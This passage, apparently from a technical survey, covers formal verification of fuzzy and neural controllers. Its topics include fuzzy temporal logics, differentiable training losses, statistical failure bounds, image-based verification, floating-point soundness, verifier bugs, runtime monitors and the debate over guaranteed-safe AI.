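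Xiang and colleagues also define "backward safety", the distance between the permitted starting states and those that could lead to a violation. Here it is 5 degrees with or without the attack, because the controller still cools from any starting temperature above 102. A designer who looked only at this number would miss the attack's effect.

### Degrees of truth over time

Fuzzy temporal logics apply "always" and "eventually" to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Gödel-Dummett linear temporal logic* (2023) studies a logic based on the minimum, in which the example run is "always far" to degree 0.05.

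Here the degree is the margin divided by 10 and cut off at 0 and 1. The cut-offs lose information, since distances of 4 metres and 0 metres both get degree 0. However, degrees have no units, so one can combine a distance with a speed. The result then depends on where each membership function starts and ends. A positive degree guarantees that the distance meets the 5-metre limit only because "far" starts at exactly 5 metres. If "far" rose from 3 to 13 metres instead, a distance of 4 metres would have degree 0.1 and still violate the requirement.

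T-norms other than the minimum make the degree of an "always" statement depend on the length of the run. If a car is far to degree 0.99 at each of 100 measurements, "always far" has degree 0.99 with the minimum, 0.37 with the product and 0 with the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

Requirements can also be vague about time, as in "the car should soon slow down". *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (2012) presents a logic for such statements but leaves a verification technique to future work. *RELAX incorporating uncertainty* describes a requirements language that reads like structured English and is defined in fuzzy temporal logic. Its case study, a smart home for assisted living, came from an industrial partner, but the paper is about writing requirements rather than proving that a system meets them.

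Dynamic logics with graded truth extend the formula [α]Q, "Q holds after every run of α". Madeira (2026), in *A brief overview in Dynamic Logics*, gives a construction that works for many sets of truth values. Let α(w, w′) be the degree to which the program α can lead from state w to state w′. With Łukasiewicz operations, the degree of [α]Q in w is

the lowest value of min(1, 1 − α(w, w′) + Q(w′)) over all states w′.

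If every transition is either fully possible or impossible, this is the lowest degree of Q among the states that α can reach. With graded transitions, the degree can be well above 0 even when α can reach a state that violates Q. Suppose a program reaches a safe state with degree 1 and a crash with degree 0.3. "Safe after every run" then has degree min(1, 1 − 0.3 + 0) = 0.7, whereas it would be false in ordinary dynamic logic.

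Using degrees of truth also requires a way to assign them. *On Interval Dynamic Logic* (Santiago, Bedregal and colleagues, 2016) points out that no standard method assigns exact degrees to real systems, and it uses intervals instead. Much of the other work is theoretical. For example, *On Graded Concurrent PDL* (2025) proves completeness results for a graded logic of programs that run in parallel.

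Applications to real controllers are hard to find. Researchers have tried model checking for fuzzy temporal logic on memory circuits for fuzzy hardware, and Madeira's examples of graded dynamic logic have two states or a few lines of code. No one seems to have used either family to verify a fuzzy controller in a physical plant. The proofs about the pendulum, the drone and the StarCraft squad all used true-or-false requirements. STL is better established in control, where *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) and *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) use its margins.

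### Turning a requirement into a training loss

Fuzzy logic is also used in training neural networks. A differentiable logic translates a requirement into a numerical function of the network's outputs, and the function's gradient guides training towards satisfying the requirement. In DL2, for example, the requirement "brake at 3 m/s² or more" becomes the loss max(0, 3 − braking), and "and" adds the losses of its parts. Fuzzy t-norms can be used instead, in which case training is used to raise the degree of truth.

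The choice of t-norm decides which parts of a requirement training will improve. The table gives the gradient of "A and B", that is, how fast its degree rises when the degree of A or of B rises:

| T-norm | Gradient at A = 0.7, B = 0.6 | Gradient at A = 0.3, B = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 for A, 1 for B | 1 for A, 0 for B |
| Product | 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B | 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 for each | 0 for each |

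With the minimum, training works only on the condition that currently has the lower degree of truth. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, training gets no signal when the two degrees add up to less than 1, which *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows can be half of all cases. For n conditions, this t-norm gives a signal only when the degrees add up to more than n − 1, according to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026). Ten conditions therefore need an average degree above 0.9.

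The product t-norm passes a gradient to both conditions. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) compared the three t-norms on 20 symbolic problems and found that the product consistently did best. But the gradient for each condition is the product of all the other conditions' degrees, so with ten conditions at degree 0.5 it is only 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and, as *logLTN* (2023) explains, avoids the numerical problems of multiplying many small numbers.

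No logic has every desirable property. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare seven logics and check many of their properties with a proof assistant. They build on a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas, which concerns three properties of "and":

- Improving any one condition improves the whole.
- Repeating a condition changes nothing.
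- The grouping of conditions doesn't matter.

No operation can have all three properties. The minimum lacks the first, and the product lacks the second. With the product, stating a requirement twice changes the training, because 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested how well such training prepares a network for verification. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with different logics, including their own, QLL, which uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. The requirement was local robustness. They first searched for violations by following gradients, then ran the verifier Marabou on a random sample of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query.

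| Training | No violation found by gradient search | Proved | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| STL-based | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

For the three t-norms, the gradient search found no violation in more than 90% of cases, but Marabou disproved the requirement in more than 99%. The search probably missed violations because it followed the gradient of the same logic used to train the network. In fuzzy logics and DL2, this gradient becomes zero as soon as a requirement holds, so it cannot guide the search towards a nearby violation. The different gradients of the three t-norms hardly affected the results.

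QLL did best, but its share of cases proved varied between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. In another test, on pictures of dice, Marabou proved 14.7% of the cases for QLL, 6.2% for a network trained without any logic, and between 2.9% and 5.9% for the three t-norms. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, and none involves a controller. An earlier paper, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023), found that these logics also add a training setting that is hard to tune and strongly affects the outcome.

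A low loss is not a proof, mainly because training computes the loss only at sampled inputs. Even if the loss is 0 at every sample, there could be violations at the inputs between them, and the average loss can be low despite a serious violation at one sample.

The smooth formula may also differ from the real requirement. In QLL, a value of 0 or less counts as true. Suppose two conditions are slightly violated, each with the value 0.1. With the smoothness setting from the experiment, their "or" has the value 0.1 − (ln 2)/5 ≈ −0.04, which counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues have no bound linking the loss to the real requirement. Set-based training of barrier certificates has such a link, because its loss comes from sound bounds over whole regions.

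### Failure rates from sampled runs

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. An engineer who sees 3,000 runs without a failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. After a single successful run, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%, so an engineer can infer little about the next run from the three distances at the start.

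As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3/n when none of the n runs fails. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure.

This calculation works for any controller, because it uses nothing about how the controller computes its output. It does need several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. Successive steps of one run are not, so the airship's 30,000 simulated steps without a crash count for much less than 30,000 runs.
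- The test conditions occur as often as they will in use. Simulated runs also need an accurate simulator.
- The controller stays the same. If a run fails and the engineer repairs the controller, the count starts again with new runs.

A controller with a low failure rate can still have a counterexample to its safety property. The car that steered around two obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, this suggests a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. The possible violation that ReachECO found could occur in that 0.3% of runs.

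### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a lower limit for the next run's safety margin instead of a failure rate. Suppose an engineer records the safety margins of 99 runs and sorts them. If the next run comes from the same source, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest recorded margin is therefore at most 5%. If the fifth-lowest margin is 0.3 metres, the engineer can predict a margin of at least 0.3 metres with 95% probability.

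The same method can correct a prediction. Suppose a neural model predicts the distance to the car ahead, and the 95th-smallest of its 99 recorded errors is 0.4 metres. The next error will be at most 0.4 metres with at least 95% probability, even if the model is poor. Subtracting this 0.4 metres from a predicted safety margin of 0.5 metres leaves a margin of 0.1 metres.

The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same runs is equally likely, but they don't have to be independent. A change of weather or traffic breaks exchangeability. The controller can also break it if it starts to react to the predictions, because this changes the runs.

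The 95% is also an average over all conditions and over possible sets of recorded runs. The true figure could be 99% on straight roads and 60% on wet bends, if wet bends are rare.

### Probabilities computed from a model

Probabilistic reachability analysis calculates the chance of a violation from a model of the disturbances. Suppose a car starts 2 metres above its distance limit. At each step, a disturbance reduces this margin by 1 metre with probability 0.1, and otherwise the controller restores it to 2 metres. A violation takes two disturbances in a row, so the probability of a violation within two steps is 0.1² = 1%. Within three steps it is 1% + 0.9 · 1% = 1.9%, because the two disturbances can also come after a first step without one.

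In general, the calculation works backwards from the horizon. The chance of a violation within k + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the chance within k steps. When the states are continuous, a tool can divide them into cells and bound the chance of moving from each cell to any other. To do this, it needs bounds on the controller's command in each cell, which the methods for networks and fuzzy rules can supply.

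The result is a proof about a probability, but it depends on the disturbance model. If one disturbance raises the probability of another to 0.5, the chance of a violation within two steps rises from 1% to 5%.

A function similar to a barrier certificate can limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, even over unlimited time. The function must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability is then at most the function's value at the start. In the example, no such function gives a useful limit, because two disturbances in a row will eventually occur.

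Probabilities can also apply to margins. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) applies STL margins to random models, where each run has its own margin. Two controllers may both fail in 1% of runs, but one may violate the limit by 10 centimetres and the other by 4 metres.

### Using the numbers with a proof

A safety margin is the easiest number to combine with a proof. If a proof shows that the distance stays at least 0.5 metres above the limit in every run of the model, and real distances differ from the model's by at most 0.3 metres, then the real car's distance stays at least 0.2 metres above the limit. A margin from one simulated run can't support this argument, because another run may have a smaller margin.

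A degree of truth can serve as a safety margin if it can be converted back into a physical quantity. For example, if the degree of "far" increases with distance and is 0.05 at 5.5 metres, proving that it is at least 0.05 in every reachable state also proves that the distance is always at least 5.5 metres. A degree of 0.7 that comes from graded transitions can't be converted this way. A training loss computed at samples can help an engineer choose which network to verify, but it adds nothing to the proof.

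Probabilities are most useful for estimating how often a proof's assumptions fail. Suppose a proof covers every trip on which the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and 3,000 independent recorded trips contain no harder braking. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of trips break the assumption, and only those trips can end in a safety violation. If the car's own behaviour does not affect how the vehicle ahead brakes, the recorded trips remain valid after engineers retrain the network or edit the fuzzy rules, and they only have to repeat the proof.

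## Sensors, plant models and running code that the proof does not cover

A proof about a car assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. It also assumes that the sensors measure the gap between the two vehicles correctly, that the car responds to its brakes as the plant's equations predict, and that the software computes the same commands as the controller in the formula.

### Errors in the measurements

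Small measurement errors are easy to include in a proof. Suppose a radar's readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the closing speed. At a measured closing speed of 20 m/s, the true speed may be 20.5 m/s, and full braking at 6 m/s² then needs 35 metres. The measured gap must therefore be at least 35.5 metres, compared with 33.3 for a perfect sensor. This calculation is the same for a fuzzy and a neural controller, because both take the same two inputs.

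A network can also take camera images as input. To prove that it steers correctly whenever the runway is ahead, an engineer would need a single formula that describes every image of a runway, in every light and weather, and no such formula exists. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that geometric bounds on the images work well in structured settings such as landing or lane keeping, but poorly elsewhere.

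### Replacing the camera with an image generator

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network. The example is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. An existing network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from each image. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

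The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Its inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the estimating network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which a verifier can bound.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. They started with every position on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds the reachable set shrank to a region near the centreline and stopped changing. The analysis could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway from states near the edge with the nose pointing outwards.

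The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The team measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This exposed a fault in one of their two generators, which had learned only views between the centreline dashes. The other came much closer to the training images. Even a near match leaves a gap in the proof, because the few pixels that differ may change the estimating network's output. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

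A fuzzy steering controller would have the same problem. The steering formula in the example has only two weights, and all the difficulty comes from the network that reads the image. A fuzzy controller would also need p and θ from that network, so its proof would depend on the same assumption about images.

### Larger images and physical conditions

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced two sources of error in this method. It analysed the plant together with the networks, which keeps the link between state and command, and followed two control steps before rounding the result outwards to whole cells. The aircraft's final region shrank from 661 cells to 240.

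They also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle up to 60 metres away. A network reads an image and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The analysis divides the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. When it rounded the possible states out to whole cells after every step, it proved no cell safe, not even for a car nearly at rest 60 metres away. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but some of its possible positions cross into the next cell, and rounding then adds all 60 centimetres of that cell. After about a hundred steps, the computed set of positions reaches the obstacle.

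With rounding only after every third step, the analysis proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found unsafe runs from another 3,463, and 3,868 remained unresolved. The controller was much easier to analyse when the network set the brakes only 5 times a second. The unresolved share fell from 39% to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. The controller also became slightly worse, as the number of cells with unsafe runs rose by 4.4%.

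In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later used the same kind of image generator for the braking problem and either proved safety or found an unsafe run for every cell. They first searched for failures, then combined forward analysis with backward analysis from the unsafe states.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a different generator, whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. Each variable has a stated range, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. With the earlier generators, a range of latent values had no clear physical meaning. The new generator reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. On colour images, for which nobody had reported verification results, the procedure resolved over 80% of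 the states. Akinwande and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator accurately reproduces the camera's images.

### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

Verification can also leave out the images and bound the error in the estimated state instead. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, where e is the worst possible error within fixed limits.

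Take the taxiing aircraft again, and let l(x) = 10 − |p| be its distance in metres from the runway's edge. Let Vₖ(x) be the smallest such distance over the next k steps under the worst errors. Then V₀(x) = l(x), and

Vₖ₊₁(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest Vₖ(x′),

where x′ ranges over the next states that the permitted errors can cause. The aircraft is safe from x if the value is positive. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this rule, and a program solves it backwards in time on a grid of states.

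Lin and colleagues took the error limits from a test set of simulator images. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds, assuming limits that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits that cover 99.7%, the same steering formula fails, although formulas with other weights still pass.

If the aircraft used one image per second and the errors were independent, the excluded 0.32% would mean that about 6% of 20-second runs contained at least one error beyond the limits. The proof doesn't cover these runs, although many might still be safe because it allows for the worst permitted error at every moment.

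When the controller is a network, alpha-beta-CROWN bounds its commands over all the estimates the true state could produce. The method then assumes the worst command within those bounds. In a test with a small rover and one obstacle, the older tool NNV marked a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's set. In another rover test, 10,000 random runs from each grid state missed many of the unsafe states the new method found.

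The same scheme would work for a fuzzy controller, whose commands over a small box of estimates are easy to bound. For either kind of controller, a strict proof would also need a bound on the numerical error between grid points. The grid limits the method to a few state variables, because at 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points and six need about a trillion.

### A plant that differs from its model

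In *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (2018), Mitsch writes that any model of a physical system, however detailed, deviates from the real world. The proved properties are guaranteed to hold only if the real system fits the model.

On a wet road, for example, brakes that deliver 6 m/s² in the model may deliver only 4 m/s². Stopping from a closing speed of 20 m/s then takes 50 metres instead of 33. A proof that assumes 6 m/s² no longer guarantees safety, whether the controller uses fuzzy rules or a neural network. Engineers can instead prove safety for every deceleration from 4 to 6 m/s², but the car must then keep a longer gap on dry roads too.

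Some plants are too complicated for hand-written equations, so engineers train a network to predict their motion. Shen and Chou do this for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They note that the guarantees hold for the learned plant, and they suggest adding error limits from conformal prediction, which would make the guarantees probabilistic.

Shen and Chou's training also rewards plant models whose reachable sets stay small. This makes verification easier, but it could favor a model that underestimates how quickly small differences grow in the real plant. They compared the reachable sets with 64 sampled runs of the true dynamics for each starting set. The sets matched the runs more closely than with ordinary training, but samples cannot rule out an underestimate. A Takagi-Sugeno plant model with rules fitted to data needs the same scrutiny.

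A plant can also change after engineers have verified the controller, for instance when tyres wear or a car carries a heavy load. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a method that keeps several candidate models and permits only commands that are safe under all of them. The system can run safe experiments to find out which model is right. For example, a car with plenty of room could brake hard briefly and measure its deceleration. The method fails if none of the candidates is right.

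### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, while 1000 − 1000 + 4 gives 4. Real processors keep about 7 or 16 digits, but the effect is the same. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs it processes at once.

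In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that verifiers bound the result a network would give in exact arithmetic. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but not in the deployed network. To test the consequences, the team built digit classifiers to behave differently in different computing environments, then tested eight verifiers on them in ten set-ups. The team counted a set-up as missing the problem if it certified any image.

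| What changes the network's behaviour | Accuracy in the tested environments | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | 98.11% in one, 0.11% in the other | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 0.11% in 5 of 8, otherwise 98.11% | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 0.11% in 1 of 8, otherwise 98.11% | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 98.11% in all 8 | 10 of 10 |

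An attacker could therefore hide a fault from a verifier. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks change this much. In the toy cruise network, 32-bit arithmetic would shift the braking by less than 0.00001 m/s². The proved minimum of 4.3 m/s² is well above a requirement of 3 m/s².

For a large network, an engineer needs a proved limit on the rounding error that holds for every possible order of additions. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard. Verification is easier if the deployed system always uses the same order, precision and rounding, because the verifier can then follow the same steps.

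This problem mainly affects neural controllers. In a fuzzy controller like the pendulum's, at most four rules apply at a time, and simple code can add their outputs in a fixed order. Murphi avoids the problem by running the controller's own code.

### Fewer bits and new weights

Engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on small hardware. This changes the function the network computes. For example, rounding the weights and constants of the toy cruise network to multiples of 1/8 changes the weight 0.1 to 0.125. At a gap of 22 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the rounded network brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4.3, so a proof that the original network brakes at 4 m/s² or more does not apply to the rounded one.

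Quantisation can make a fuzzy controller fail more abruptly. At a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 2.01 m/s, only the toy controller's first rule applies, with strength 0.001. The controller divides by the total strength, so it still commands full braking at 6 m/s². If the software stores degrees in 8 bits, the smallest positive degree is about 0.004, so the strength rounds to 0. The controller then computes 0/0 and gives no command.

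For both kinds of controller, the remedy is to verify the quantised version, which can also make it easier for the proof to cover the running code. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step, as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits. Such numbers can be added exactly in any order, as long as the total stays within range.

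Retraining also invalidates a proof. If it lowers the toy network's first output weight from 1.5 to 1, the minimum braking in the earlier example falls from 4.3 to 2.9 m/s², just below the required 3. If an engineer changes one rule's output in a two-input fuzzy grid, an open-loop check has to be repeated for at most four cells. Retraining a network rarely leaves so much of the earlier check valid.

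### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some have reported false properties as proved. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. The organisers later found these results unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

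Such errors are hard to detect when no other tool can find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the 26 classifiers in *SoundnessBench* to have 206 known counterexamples that the usual gradient searches do not find. A verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases must have a bug. The test revealed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues state that all its instances have counterexamples, so any claimed proof is suspect. But developers also know the right answers in advance, which the original benchmark prevents by mixing in instances without planted counterexamples. A verifier that passes either version may still have bugs that the benchmark's networks do not trigger.

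A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier produce a proof that a small, separate program checks, as Marabou can in some modes. The user then needs to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues point out that this works only for verifiers built to produce such proofs. It also doesn't solve the problem of rounding, because even a correct proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network.

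KeYmaera X takes a similar approach for the plant. According to Platzer, its correctness depends on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and researchers have checked the soundness of its logic in two other theorem provers. Solver bugs can affect proofs about fuzzy controllers too, but neural verification more often relies on fast numerical code that is hard to check.

### Checking commands while the system runs

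A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof hold. ModelPlex, the component of KeYmaera X that extracts conditions from a control envelope, produces such monitors with proofs of their correctness. Mitsch explains that the theorem prover does the computationally demanding reasoning about differential equations in advance. The monitor then only has to do quick arithmetic on the sensor values, the command and their recent history.

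For example, at a gap of 1.4 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the toy network's command of 4.4 m/s² violates the envelope. The monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller brakes fully at 6 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the gap is 1.03 metres, and the car needs 0.96 metres to bring the closing speed to zero, so it is still safe.

The monitor also compares the next measurement with the plant model, which predicts a closing speed of 3.4 m/s. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the closing speed is 3.6 m/s instead. An accurate sensor reveals the mismatch, but too late for the car to stop in time, because the gap is 1.02 metres and braking at 4 m/s² needs 1.62 metres.

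Platzer also describes VeriPhy, which turns a verified model into machine code with a chain of formal proofs. The resulting program checks commands from an unverified controller and blocks the unsafe ones. Because the program checks the controller's actual output, its safety guarantee does not depend on how the controller rounds, whether engineers have retrained it or whether a network verifier has a bug. The program works equally well with fuzzy rules, if it treats a missing command as unsafe.

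Verifying the controller is still useful when a monitor can overrule it. If the monitor often overrules the network, the car drives mostly like its fallback controller, and verification can show in advance whether this will happen. The fallback must also be safe in every state the system can reach, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop as a car can.

Monitors can also help during training. A reinforcement learning program usually has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a crash, whereas a monitor identifies an unsafe action immediately. Platzer reports experiments in which a graded monitor, which measures how far the real behaviour departs from the model, guided a learning system back to safe behaviour. The experiments did not prove that this recovery always occurs.

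Sensor errors remain a problem for monitors. If a camera network reports a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 20, the monitor receives the same wrong number as the controller and may approve a dangerous command. Platzer's guarantee therefore applies only if sensor errors stay within known bounds. A separate radar would reduce the risk.

### The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

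Researchers disagree about how far such guarantees can extend. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The taxiing study has the same structure on a small scale. The image generator and the aircraft's equations form the world model, and the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

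In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model well enough, and that the initial conditions would be very hard to measure rigorously enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept Dickson's first point, since they define their guarantee relative to a world model, and Mitsch makes the same reservation. The disagreement is about whether engineers can build an adequate model and show that it is adequate. For a car's brakes, they can measure deceleration on many surfaces and prove safety for the whole range. For camera images, the studies so far compare them with simulator images, which provides much weaker evidence. We can't infer much from either case about the far more complex systems that Dickson has in mind.

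Even with a good model, the evidence for its assumptions limits how strong a quantitative guarantee can be. Suppose a proof shows that a car fails on at most one trip in a billion if the model's assumptions hold. If the only evidence for those assumptions is 3,000 independent trips without a violation, the overall limit on the failure rate is still about 0.1%, a million times higher than the proved figure. More evidence about the sensors and the plant would lower this limit, but more precise verification would not. Platzer likewise regards justifying the bounds on sensor errors as the real remaining challenge.
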